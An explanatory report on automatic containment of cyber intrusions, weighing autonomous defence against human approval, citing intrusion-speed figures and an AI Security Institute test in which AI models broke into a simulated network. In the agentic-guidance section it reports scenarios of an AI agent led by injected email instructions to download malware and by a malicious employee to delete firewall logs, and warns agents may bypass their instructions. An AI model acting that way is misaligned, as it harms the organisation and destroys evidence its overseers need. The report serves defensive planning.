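# Automatic containment of cyber intrusions: limited machine action and the decisions left to people

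## What containment means and what makes an action small or large

Automatic containment is the use of software to stop a computer intrusion from spreading, without waiting for a person to examine it first. Within seconds, security software can cut one machine off from the rest of an organisation's network, cancel one login or block one outside address. Staff then investigate, remove the intruder and repair the damage. Most of these automatic actions are small, and staff can reverse them quickly, but closely related commands can lock out a whole workforce or erase the only copy of a file. Practitioners disagree about which actions software should take alone, which need a person's approval each time, and how far limits people set in advance can replace that approval.

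### How an intrusion unfolds

Intruders tend to start on an unimportant machine and work towards what they want, which gives defenders a chance to contain them before they reach it. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts intruders' methods by purpose. The current version lists 15 purposes, called "tactics", and a typical intrusion involves a handful of them.

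An intrusion begins with initial access, which means getting into the network. Common routes include phishing emails, flaws in internet-facing programs, and remote-access services, according to the *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). At this point the intruder may control only one laptop, with one employee's permissions.

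To get further, the intruder needs credentials, which prove identity to a system and can be passwords, keys, certificates or tokens. Windows computers keep login secrets in the memory of a program called LSASS, and an intruder who can read that memory may gain access to the accounts of other people who have used the machine. An administrator's account is especially valuable because it gives access to many machines. The intruder can use it for lateral movement, which means spreading to other computers, for example by logging in through remote desktop or installing malicious programs with the organisation's own deployment tools.

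The last stage is theft, encryption or both. Ransomware groups often copy the data out first and threaten to publish it, then encrypt what remains and demand payment. These may not be the people who broke in, because malware operators often sell their access. The stages can also come in a different order. For example, an intruder who has bought a working password has a credential before getting in.

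In a case from August 2023, an intrusion was stopped in the middle of the sequence. According to Microsoft, attackers had got into the network of a medical research laboratory and were typing their commands by hand. They used remote desktop to reach a database server and extracted credentials there, as the first step in an attempt to get into 55 other devices. Microsoft's security software then shut them out of the laboratory's machines before they had encrypted anything.

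### Where containment sits

The usual American reference on responding to cyber incidents is Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2012 edition described the work as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. A specialist team worked through the cycle when an incident occurred, and usually finished within a day or two. The third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), dropped the cycle on the grounds that incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months.

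Their model uses the six functions of NIST's general framework for managing cyber risk. Govern, Identify and Protect are ongoing activities that prepare an organisation. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the incident response itself, and containment is part of Respond. Lessons from any function can change the others at any time, not only after a final review.

Nelson and colleagues define containment as "preventing the expansion of an incident". Eradication follows and removes whatever would let the intruder stay or return, such as malware and unrepaired flaws. Recovery returns systems to normal use, often from clean backups. Containment alone leaves a machine infected, but it gives people time to remove the intruder.

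Containment and eradication overlap in practice. Nelson and colleagues give disabling a breached user account as an example of eradication, whereas CISA lists withdrawing privileged access under containment and changing passwords under both. The same command can belong to either category depending on its purpose, which may be to restrict the intruder now or to remove the intruder once investigators know how far the intrusion reached. In this report, containment means action that stops an intrusion from spreading or doing more harm, before the intruder is removed and the systems are restored.

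Nelson and colleagues urge organisations to find incidents early, but they also note that the signs may be more obvious later, when the damage may be much larger. Acting early means acting on weaker evidence, so some early actions will affect employees who have done nothing wrong. An alarm, or an action taken on it, is called a false positive when there was no intrusion.

The security operations team, which may be in-house or contracted, watches the alarms, investigates them and carries out the response. Each computer runs an endpoint agent, security software that reports activity and can carry out commands. The agent described in Palo Alto Networks' *Response actions* (2024) can isolate the machine, run scripts on it, delete files, or give an investigator a remote session. The identity provider, such as Microsoft's Entra ID or Okta, is the central service that checks logins and issues tokens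 for an organisation, so disabling an account there cuts off its access to every service that relies on the provider. A response playbook is a set of prepared steps for a particular kind of incident. Nelson and colleagues mean steps for people to follow, but in security products the word can also mean scripts that software runs.

### Four properties of a response

Official guidance asks responders to weigh the side effects of containment. CISA lists harm to operations and services, the time and resources a measure takes, how complete it is, and its effect on evidence. According to a summary by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the 2012 edition of the NIST guide had much the same criteria. CISA's list does not include whether the action can be undone. This omission is tolerable when a person has looked at the case and chosen the measure, but serious when software acts on an alarm that may be wrong,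 because undoing the action is then the main remedy for the mistake.

Adding reversibility gives four properties by which to judge any response.

Blast radius is the set of systems, people and services that an action can affect, including those that depend on its target. Those dependents mostly determine its size, so it can't be judged from the command alone. Isolation, for example, cuts a machine's network connections but leaves it running and within investigators' reach. Isolating one salesperson's laptop is a minor matter, but isolating the server that checks everyone's logins stops the organisation's work. Similarly, disabling a clerk's account inconveniences the clerk, but disabling a service account, which is used only by software, can break every program that logs in with it.

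An action is reversible if staff can undo its effects within a time the organisation can tolerate. Product documentation generally covers undoing the command, not its consequences. Microsoft promises that security staff can undo every action its automatic system takes. Its *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes a short procedure in which staff select the device or account, then release or re-enable it. This restores the connection, but the organisation still loses any order that a customer placed elsewhere in the meantime. An action is destructive if it permanently removes data, evidence or access, or if its harm remains after staff undo the command.

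Duration is how long the measure stays in force. Nelson and colleagues distinguish an emergency workaround that must end within hours, a temporary one that should end within two weeks, and a permanent solution. Software can enforce such a limit itself. For example, Microsoft's automatic device isolation, still in preview, is time-limited. Without an expiry, a mistaken block lasts until somebody notices it, which could take weeks on a service that people use once a month.

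The effect on evidence matters because investigators need to learn how the intruder got in and where else the intruder has been. Much of that evidence may be in a computer's working memory, which is erased when the power goes off. For this reason CISA's *I've Been Hit By Ransomware!*, a checklist for victims, advises switching a machine off only when nobody can disconnect it from the network. For cloud systems, CISA advises taking a snapshot, a copy of the storage at one moment, for investigators to examine later.

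### Why one property does not settle the others

It is tempting to fold all this into a single scale from mild to drastic. The trouble is that the properties come apart.

A shutdown of the whole network is technically reversible. Technicians can switch the network back on, perhaps the same afternoon, and the computers' disks and memory may be untouched. But if the shutdown caused a hospital to postpone operations or a factory to lose a batch halfway through production, the harm outlasts the outage, and the action was destructive by the definition above. Deleting one encryption key affects a single object, and most of the staff will never hear of it, but if no copy of the key exists, whatever it protected is permanently unreadable. Powering off a laptop is narrow, brief and easy to reverse, except that the contents of its memory are lost.

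The properties affect one another. A company that can withstand an outage for an hour may be ruined if it lasts a week, so a longer duration can turn a reversible action into a destructive one. The properties are independent only in the sense that a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the others.

The ratings below assume an ordinary office network with working backups. For actions that target one machine or account, they also assume that few others depend on it.

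| Response | Blast radius | Reversibility | Duration | Effect on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End one login session | One user | User logs in again | Moments | Very little |
| Block one outside address | Everyone who uses that address | Remove the rule | Until removal or expiry | Little; logs of blocked attempts can add some |
| Isolate one machine | The machine and its dependants | Release it | Hours to days | Memory and disk survive |
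| Disable one account | One person, or every program using a service account | Re-enable it | Until staff act | Little |
| Power off one machine | The machine and its dependants | Restart it | Until restart | Destroys working memory |
| Reset every password | Everyone, and much of the software | Old passwords do not return; access does, unevenly | Hours to weeks of disruption | Little |
| Delete a suspect file everywhere | Every machine that holds it | Only from a copy | Permanent | Destroys the sample unless someone saved it |
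| Delete one encryption key | Whatever data the key protects | None without a copy | Permanent | Can make evidence unreadable |
| Disable single sign-on and remote access | Most staff, all remote workers | Switch on again; lost work remains | Hours to days | Little |
| Take the whole network offline | The organisation and its customers | Reconnect; harm from the outage remains | Hours to weeks | Machines keep theirs; central logging may stop |
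| Wipe and rebuild servers | The servers and all that depends on them | Data only, from backups | Permanent for anything without a backup | Destroys disk and memory unless copied first |

Ending a session is one of the smallest responses to an intrusion. Appel, a security practitioner, lists it among the measures Microsoft's system can use to contain a user. Wiping servers is one of the largest responses. It strictly belongs to eradication and recovery, but it also stops an intruder.

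The actions in the rows in between are easier to misjudge. CrowdStrike, a security company, says that responders can quickly reset passwords for the accounts an attacker is using, but it advises planning before resetting them for every account in the organisation, including service accounts, so as not to make the disruption worse. The Palo Alto Networks product can perform the action in the file-deletion row with its "search and destroy" command, which covers known and *suspected* malicious files. If the suspicion is wrong, the command removes a legitimate file from every computer that has it.

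The four properties don't measure whether an action works. Isolating one machine is small on all of them, yet it may achieve little against an intruder who holds five others, and it may even do harm. CISA warns that intruders sometimes watch an organisation's communications to learn whether anyone has noticed them. If responders isolate machines without coordination, the intruder may hurry to move elsewhere or set off ransomware across the network before responders take it offline. CISA therefore tells responders to coordinate isolation and to talk by phone. Delaying containment to learn more about the intruder is also risky. Nelson and colleagues caution that the attacker could gain further access or compromise other systems during the delay.

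### From blocked traffic to containment by default

Software has acted against intruders on its own for more than two decades. An intrusion prevention system inspects network traffic as it passes through and drops whatever matches the pattern of a known attack. This action is narrow, often affecting a single connection. The system is weak against an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, because the traffic looks like an employee's. Products for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) allowed broader action by letting a team write its procedure as a script, or playbook, that ran across several systems. When an alarm sounded, for example, a script could look up the address, disable the account and open a ticket. The organisation's own staff decided which alarm led to which action, and they wrote and maintained the scripts.

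In November 2022 Microsoft introduced automatic attack disruption, with built-in responses. The system combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident, uses several kinds of machine-learning model to identify the machines and accounts the attacker controls, and then contains them. According to Microsoft, it interrupted 38 email-fraud attacks at 27 organisations during a private trial. In October 2023 the company extended the system to customers who had only its endpoint agent, and turned on by default a new measure that blocks a compromised user on every protected device. With a product like this, an organisation that only installs the agent gets automatic containment, which SOAR did not provide unless the organisation set it up. Microsoft lets customers exempt particular users, devices and addresses but recommends against it. In NIST's guidance,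 Nelson and colleagues ask organisations only to consider automatic containment, such as moving a compromised computer to an isolated network, but firmly recommend that incident handlers be able to choose and carry out containment by hand, either instead of the automatic measures or alongside them.

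## Three views on who should decide

NIST's guidance lets each organisation choose how much of its containment to automate, and advisers disagree about that choice. Some want software to act alone, because an intruder can use every minute spent waiting for approval. Others want a person to approve each action that could disrupt work. A third group wants people to decide in advance what the software may do, then let it act without further approval.

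Security writers often describe these arrangements by where a person stands relative to a "loop". The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, uses these terms in interim advice about AI agents, which the technology news site DIGIT reported on in August 2026. A human in the loop approves an action before it happens, and a human on the loop watches and can intervene. When the human is out of the loop, nobody reviews the action. Limits set beforehand fit this scheme badly, because a person decided weeks earlier that the software could cut off laptops, even though nobody is in the loop when it cuts one off at three in the morning.

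### Letting the machine act alone

The main argument for full autonomy is that human approval takes too long. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, argued that defenders should take AI "off the leash" so that they can detect and remove threats at machine speed. An article published by AFCEA, an American association for people who work in military communications and intelligence, makes a similar argument. According to its author, most security operations centres still require an operator to check before anyone isolates a compromised server or revokes an API token (a credential that lets one program use another). The author puts the wait at 20 minutes and calls it "an eternity" against an attacking program that runs by itself. On this view, the defenders' tools are good enough, and the problem is the policy that makes them wait.

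Automating everything except the approval therefore achieves little, as Opie of Holocron Security argues in BizTechReports' *Machine-Speed Cyber Warfare Forces Shift Beyond Human-in-the-Loop Security Models* (2026). Many products use software to rank alarms or organize the workflow, but they still need a person's approval to act, so in Opie's view the gap remains. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If an approval takes 20 minutes, cutting the time needed to read the alarm from one minute to one second hardly matters.

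Kevin Mandia, who founded the incident-response company Mandiant, told the *Wall Street Journal* that "you can't have a human in the loop" because the defence would then be too slow (quoted in Berrey, 2025, *Speed Is a Trap*).

Aubley, Opie and Mandia all have something to sell. Aubley is chief executive of Sevii, which offers autonomous defence, and Holocron Security is also a vendor. Mandia was launching Armadin, a company with a reported target valuation of $600 million, on the premise that defences must be fully autonomous. They may still be right, but their commercial interests are a reason to look for the same argument from someone who dislikes the sales pitch.

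MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) was written by the researcher who stopped WannaCry, ransomware that spread itself across the world in 2017. It disputes that AI has suddenly made attackers fast, since self-spreading attacks go back to 1988, and that only AI can stop them. But it criticizes slow approval as strongly as the vendors do. After an alarm, the security team checks that it is genuine and declares an incident. Other departments then discuss the response before somebody carries it out. The whole process can take days. A faster analyst doesn't solve this. If the remedy takes 30 minutes and the intruder needs 29 to move on, the remedy comes too late even if the analyst responds instantly.

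MalwareTech would skip the discussion for alarms that are rarely wrong. The article's main example is credential dumping, the theft of login secrets from a computer's memory. Ordinary users almost never set off that alarm by accident. For most alarms of this kind, MalwareTech recommends immediately isolating the machine from both the internet and the internal network and locking the credentials. The reason given is that staff can reconnect a machine or unlock an account later, but they can't undo a ransomware attack. Nearly every endpoint agent can already take these steps without generative AI.

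That last remark is an argument about relative losses, which some invented figures can illustrate. Suppose that isolating a laptop by mistake loses one employee an hour of work, and that a ransomware outage loses a thousand employees a 40-hour week. The outage wastes 40,000 times as many hours, so automatic isolation is worthwhile if it prevents one outage in about 40,000 uses. If the target is instead a login server that all thousand employees need, a mistaken isolation loses a thousand hours, and the action has to prevent an outage about once in every 40 uses. In general, if *p* is the chance that acting at once prevents damage *D*, and a mistaken action causes a loss *C*, then acting at once is worthwhile when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. The argument for speed is therefore much stronger for a laptop than for a server.

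MalwareTech and the vendors also want to delegate different things. Under MalwareTech's proposal, staff choose which alarms lead to which actions, and the software carries out their choice. Mandia's fully autonomous defence would let the software make that choice too. MalwareTech doubts that AI agents are ready to do so. An attacking agent only has to reach its goal, and usually learns at once whether a step worked. A defending agent has to find the intruder, work out what the intruder has taken, pick a remedy and check that it succeeded, while keeping services running and staying within the law.

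### Approving each disruptive action

Berrey concedes that nobody can sort through a thousand alarms in a millisecond, but still calls Mandia's remedy "a direct path to a corporate catastrophe". Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gives fuller reasons in a September 2026 blog post, *One does not simply defend agentically*. "Agentic" describes AI that works out and takes its own steps towards a goal, usually with a large language model at its centre. Chismon starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political.

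Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports Chismon's point that an exploit either works or doesn't, and that software handles such clear signals well. Defenders often lack such clear feedback. If an account goes quiet after the software disables it, the software may have stopped an intruder or locked out a legitimate user who is away from their desk.

Failure also has different consequences for attackers and defenders. A failed attack may have no further effect, but defenders act on the live systems they are trying to protect, so their mistakes can cause the disruption they wanted to prevent. Chismon's examples are a patch that takes down the VPN, the encrypted connection that remote staff rely on, and a firewall rule that breaks a business function. For this reason Chismon wants a human to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon adds that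 some board members would see a botched defence that knocks out the company's IT as much like an attack, though they can't reprimand an attacker.

In *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, technology consultant Heaton (2026) explains what "political" means here by repeating the NCSC's examples of what holds defenders back: getting the budget to replace an old server, finding a time for patching, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it might break. These are disputes about money, priorities and blame that no product settles. Vendors see approval as a delay to remove, while Heaton sees it as the point where an organisation decides who bears a risk.

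Chismon's post offers a framework for judging the risk of automating a task by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, rather than saying that software must never act without permission. Reach and reversibility correspond closely to the blast radius and reversibility discussed in the previous section. Predictability is an important addition because staff can read a fixed rule and know what it will do, which is harder with an agent that plans its own steps. In Heaton's summary, organisations can safely start with tools that advise a person rather than change systems themselves, cover a limited set of systems, and make mistakes that are easy to undo. Chismon's own example is AI that summarises threat reports for analysts.

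The objection is to present technology, not to automatic action in principle. Chismon says that making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is an unsolved problem, and that the NCSC will soon publish a research agenda to help solve it. The agency is meanwhile building Cyber Shield, a national defence system meant to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, envisaged agents that identify weaknesses and defend against them "without necessarily needing human intervention". For now, the NCSC advises organisations not to wait for such agents and to keep improving their security in the traditional way.

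A second official text, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, deals with AI agents for all kinds of work, including purchasing and customer support. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, published it in May 2026. Its co-authors were CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance mainly concerns agents built on large language models, so it leaves out many older containment tools, such as a fixed rule that isolates a laptop after a credential-dumping alarm.

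The agencies' worries still apply to any defender who gives such an agent the power to act. An agent that monitors email has to read phishing messages, and an attacker can put instructions in one that cause the agent to download malware. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation has given an agent broad access so that it can install security patches. A malicious employee asks the agent to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, and the organisation loses evidence. In another scenario, several agents share a task such as approving payments, and afterwards nobody can establish which of them caused an error. Because somebody must still answer for the error, the agencies tell organisations to assign responsibility clearly.

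The agencies recommend that organisations use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give it broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without a person's prior approval, and put a checkpoint before any action where an error would have serious consequences, such as system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. They should hold requests to delete logs until a person has reviewed them. When an agent is uncertain, it should stop and pass the matter to a person.

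The agencies recommend human approval only for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, and they want organisations to identify these by classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide in advance when approval is necessary. They also recommend increasing an agent's independence in stages as people come to understand its behaviour. They support one form of automatic containment for the agents themselves, through rules that restrict an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly.

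The Information Security Forum, a membership body for security managers, makes a similar concession in *Why we can't let AI take the wheel of cyber defense*. It wants a human in the loop by default for any AI that can act on systems or data. But it grants that automated containment "can save your skin in the first few seconds of an attack", provided that people can audit the process and that the system hands over to them depending on its confidence level.

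Most security teams seem to be cautious as well. Darktrace's *How to evaluate AI vendors* reports a company survey of security professionals in which 14% said they let AI act without human approval. Another 74% said they were limiting its autonomy until its explanations improved. Darktrace sells AI security products, so it has an interest in the subject. Some respondents may also not have counted an endpoint agent that isolates machines under a simple rule as AI.

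### Setting limits beforehand

Pre-authorised limits are the actions, targets, rates and durations that an accountable person has approved in advance for automatic use. The approver considers a class of cases once, without time pressure, with colleagues who know which systems depend on each other. When an alert comes in, the software only has to determine whether the case belongs to that class. If this works, the organisation responds within seconds and a named person is still accountable for the response.

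The clearest official statement is in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), which, unlike the joint guidance, deals specifically with defenders' tools. The agency tells organisations to "limit autonomous actions to those that are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". Just before that, it asks for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions". Taken literally, the two conflict, because isolating a laptop is narrow and reversible but changes the laptop's state. The agency's advice on incident response suggests how to reconcile them. It describes AI running several response playbooks in parallel at machine speed, with human oversight of high-impact decisions. In uncertain cases, the AI proposes a containment action and a human responder reviews it. On this reading, AI can take small actions in clear cases, but large or doubtful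 ones must wait for a person.

American agencies have endorsed half of this arrangement. On 30 November 2026, after responding to numerous incidents in federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure, CISA warned of attackers who use agentic offensive frameworks. These are tools, such as ARTEX and PentAGI, in which language-model agents carry out stages of an intrusion. One measure in CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) is to "designate authorized users to perform preapproved and tested containment actions during an incident".

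CISA's recommendation refers to authorised users, not machines. An organisation could follow it fully with a telephone list and a script that an engineer runs by hand. CISA asks organisations to decide before an incident who may act and what that person may do, and to test the action to find out what it breaks. Deciding in advance could by itself save hours, because deliberation between departments causes much of the delay in the slow process that MalwareTech describes. It doesn't save the time needed to wake the engineer. The recommendation doesn't rule out giving the same tested script to software, but CISA did not recommend that here.

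The FBI's advice is similar. Its 90-day Countershift campaign (Mboizi, 2026, *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response*) pairs each of six changes in attackers' behaviour with a defensive measure (gHale, 2026, *As Threats Evolve, FBI Helps Operators Keep Pace*). The FBI tells organisations to defend at machine speed against attackers who use automated tools to break in faster. Its first instruction under that heading is to "decide in advance who can act in an emergency", and "who" implies a person, even at machine speed. Mboizi adds that organisations should settle who can approve actions that may interrupt critical services. The FBI also advises organisations to use AI tools to strengthen defences, limit what those tools can do and require a person's approval for important decisions.

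The FBI's list also recommends that organisations know what each password and key built into their software can reach, and how to shut it off if somebody steals it. Everything above depends on that knowledge, because a manager who approves the automatic revocation of a key without knowing what uses it has not really limited the machine's action.

Some vendors now sell the complete arrangement, with software acting inside the boundary. Sean Duca, co-founder and chief executive of getsoteria.ai, described one version on the podcast KBKast (2026). Duca complains that most security vendors allow a system to do whatever it is capable of doing. In Duca's design, the system must be sure enough that it has found an intruder, and must separately have permission for the action, within a boundary that it can neither set nor cross. The design also includes a trial stage called shadow mode and requires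 the system and the company's human specialists to agree 85% of the time. If something goes wrong, the system stops acting and hands everything back to a person.

Limits set in advance can block an action even when the system's confidence score is high. For example, a system can calculate a 99% probability that an intruder controls the payroll server and still not be allowed to disconnect it on payday.

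### Where the views part

These positions differ less than their slogans do. MalwareTech wants automatic action for alarms that staff have selected, and the six agencies want human approval for actions that staff have classified as high-impact. The remaining dispute is mostly factual, and the answers may vary by action.

Full autonomy is attractive if intruders often do serious harm before a person can respond. MalwareTech insists that response time be measured from the first alarm to the end of containment, not just until somebody reads the alarm. CISA's designated users with tested scripts may be quick enough if intruders usually need hours to do serious harm, but if they need only minutes, software is the only option fast enough, at least at night.

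The Australian rule relies on organisations being able to identify actions that are really narrow and reversible, and MalwareTech assumes that staff can always reconnect a machine. Chismon's firewall rule is a warning that people can misjudge how narrow an action is, since the rule probably looked small to whoever wrote it.

MalwareTech's view requires the software to have a low error rate for only a few kinds of alarm, while Aubley and Mandia's requires a low rate across everything the system might act on, which is a far stronger claim. The feedback problem Chismon describes makes either rate harder to measure. An organisation that can't tell whether a block stopped an intruder can't easily count the software's mistakes, and its sellers have little incentive to count them strictly.

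A limit on automatic action is useful only if the software can't exceed it and an attacker can't change it. Careful configuration is mostly enough to ensure this for a fixed rule, but it is harder to ensure for an AI agent. The six agencies warn that such agents may bypass the instructions meant to govern them, and the NCSC, in advice reported by DIGIT, tells organisations to add technical controls rather than rely on written instructions alone. Limits also go out of date. For example, a server that nobody depended on when a manager approved its automatic isolation may be running the warehouse a year later.

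Waiting for a person's approval is worthwhile if that person knows something that isn't available to the software, such as that the suspicious logins come from a test the company commissioned. But the Australian Signals Directorate lists overreliance on AI and oversight fatigue among the risks of using these tools, and either could lead an approver to accept the software's recommendations without assessing them. The board could still hold that approver responsible, but it could also hold a manager responsible for signing the limits in advance, which would avoid the delay.

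## How fast intrusions move and what early containment stops

A person can approve containment in time only if the organisation notices the intruder, decides and acts before the intruder does serious harm. Published figures on the speed of intrusions range from seconds to months, mainly because they measure different stages of different kinds of intrusion.

### Figures from incident responders

Breakout time is CrowdStrike's term for the time between an intruder's first access and lateral movement to another system. CrowdStrike (2026) reported an average breakout time of 29 minutes for the criminal intrusions it observed in 2025, with the fastest taking 27 seconds. The company described the average as a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year.

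CrowdStrike's summary gives neither the number of intrusions nor the median, so the average could come from a mix of many intruders who took hours and many who took a few minutes. The average also covers only intruders who spread, because those stopped on the first machine have no breakout time. Spreading isn't yet serious harm, but serious harm can come just as early. In one intrusion CrowdStrike observed, data theft began within four minutes of entry, according to SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026).

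*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, now part of Google. When the group that broke in passed its access to another, such as a ransomware group, the median time from entry to hand-off was 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022.

No human could approve a response within the 22-second hand-off, but the hand-off isn't when the harm occurs. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) explains that it is so fast because the group that breaks in now often installs its partner's malware during the initial infection, so the partner can start work whenever it likes. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this division of labour appeared in only 9% of the 2025 investigations. Still, the finding undermines the old habit of leaving minor malware infections for later.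 Mandiant advises security teams to treat such alarms as high priority and to remove the infection before the second group begins typing commands.

In the same investigations, the median "dwell time", the time an intruder goes undetected, was 14 days. The median was 122 days for espionage cases and for North Korean operatives working as companies' IT staff. Mandiant's clients are organisations that needed outside investigators, so the sample probably contains few intrusions that software or in-house staff stopped within minutes. The long and short figures are compatible because an intruder can reach a second machine in half an hour and then go unnoticed for a fortnight.

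### ARTEX and similar tools

All those figures describe 2025. The FBI says several groups have used ARTEX, one of the agentic tools in CISA's warning, in attacks since at least August 2026. Its user only has to state a goal in ordinary words. Such tools were meant for red teaming, in which an organisation pays people to attack it as a test.

Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's Cyber Division, said that attackers using ARTEX had gone from targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in less than three hours (Otto, 2026, *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools*). The FBI did not say how common this was. Canadian officials described incidents they had dealt with in which attackers took less than three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks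 on federal, state agencies*).

These cases are fast and their frequency is unknown, so they can't serve as averages. They also don't show that ARTEX is slower than the criminals in CrowdStrike's sample, because gaining privileged access usually takes more work than reaching a second machine. The three hours begin when the attackers choose their target. Defenders may see nothing until the attackers get in, which would leave less than three hours to respond. However, an intruder with privileged access still has to find the data and copy or encrypt it.

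Official statements about the scale of the problem are vaguer. CISA would not tell Greig how many federal agencies had suffered breaches involving these tools. Incident-response firms told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier, but that count isn't limited to attacks using AI. Britain's NCSC has observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with reports from several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

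The two agencies agree that the attacks are familiar. CISA says the tools change only the speed and number of attempts, not the attackers' tactics or the flaws they exploit. The NCSC has seen no new weaknesses exploited and believes that good basic security would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. Existing alarms and containment measures should therefore still be relevant, but defenders have to use them sooner and more often.

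The NCSC finds that the tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warns that future versions may be stealthier. CISA tells organisations to watch for large bursts of activity and disabled security tools.

### The AI Security Institute's network test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured what these models can do against a well-defended simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and the NCSC reviewed its design. In earlier tests, AISI planted a weak route for models to find, but it did not do so this time.

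Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved the Zero Energy cyber test without human help in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a fastest time of 5 hours and 18 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs with a median of 42.6 hours (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

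AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they started much like an intruder who already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. It had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

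The most important limitation for judging containment is that the test had no security team. The result shows that these models can get through a hardened network without human direction, but not whether a team would have noticed them in the second hour or whether isolating the machine they were using would have ended the attempt. Testing containment would require running the same attack with and without defenders who could respond.

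A real organisation wouldn't necessarily have 15.4 hours, either. The head start probably shortened the runs, and the strong defences probably lengthened them. The models also faced no human opponents, so they didn't need to move quickly or hide. AISI plans to separate two of these effects in the next version by testing one starting point outside the network and another with an existing foothold.

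### A time budget for approval

When a person must approve containment, four delays separate it from the intruder's first move. The detection delay (*d*) lasts until the first alarm good enough to act on. The alarm waits in a queue (*q*) until somebody opens it, that person takes time to decide (*h*), and the command takes time to execute (*e*). If the intruder needs time *T* to do the harm, containment prevents it when *d* + *q* + *h* + *e* is less than *T*. Software acting alone skips the queue and the decision, so it prevents the harm when *d* + *e* is less than *T*.

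Requiring approval therefore changes whether containment succeeds only when the alarm falls within a window of length *q* + *h* shortly before the harm. A person has time to act if the alarm comes earlier, and even the software is too late if it comes later.

The table below applies this to two deadlines. The first is a three-hour intrusion, based on the FBI's figure, with the generous assumption that defenders have the full 180 minutes from entry to prevent privileged access. The second is an encryption run that takes 20 minutes from the first file to the last. That figure and all the delays are invented. With staff on duty, the queue and the decision together take 20 minutes, the same as the wait criticized in the AFCEA article. At night, the alarm waits two hours for an on-call engineer, who needs another 40 minutes to reach a manager and get a decision. All times in the table are in minutes.

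| Situation | Detection | Queue | Decision | Execution | With approval | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-hour intrusion, early alarm, staff on duty | 30 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 51 | 31 |
| Three-hour intrusion, early alarm, at night | 30 | 120 | 40 | 1 | 191, too late | 31 |
| Three-hour intrusion, late alarm, staff on duty | 165 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 186, too late | 166 |
| Three-hour intrusion, alarm after privileged access | 240 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 261, too late | 241, too late |
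| Encryption run, staff on duty | 2 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 23, too late | 3 |
| Encryption run, analyst already watching | 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Encryption run, alarm at the end | 20 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 41, too late | 21, too late |

With staff on duty, a person can stop the three-hour intrusion if the alarm comes within the first 159 minutes. Software can stop it if the alarm comes within 179, only 20 minutes later. At night, the person needs the alarm within the first 19 minutes. So in this example the approval rule adds little delay by day, and most of the delay at night comes from having nobody on duty. An organisation could fix that by employing a night shift, if it can afford one.

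Software's advantage over duty staff grows as the deadline shrinks. If an intruder takes 29 minutes to reach a second machine, the average CrowdStrike reports, duty staff need an alarm within eight minutes to stop it. In the 27-second case, even software is too late to stop the first spread if it needs a minute to execute its command, though it may prevent the next one.

Encryption differs from the other deadlines because the damage accumulates. If the ransomware works at a steady pace, it encrypts 5% of the files every minute. Software that acts after three minutes saves 85% of the files, and an analyst who was already watching and acts after eight minutes saves 60%. The ordinary approval process takes too long to save any. A person who wants to influence the outcome has to act at an earlier stage, such as when the intruder steals credentials, or give permission beforehand. Data theft accumulates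 too, but cutting the connection can't retrieve what the intruder has already copied.

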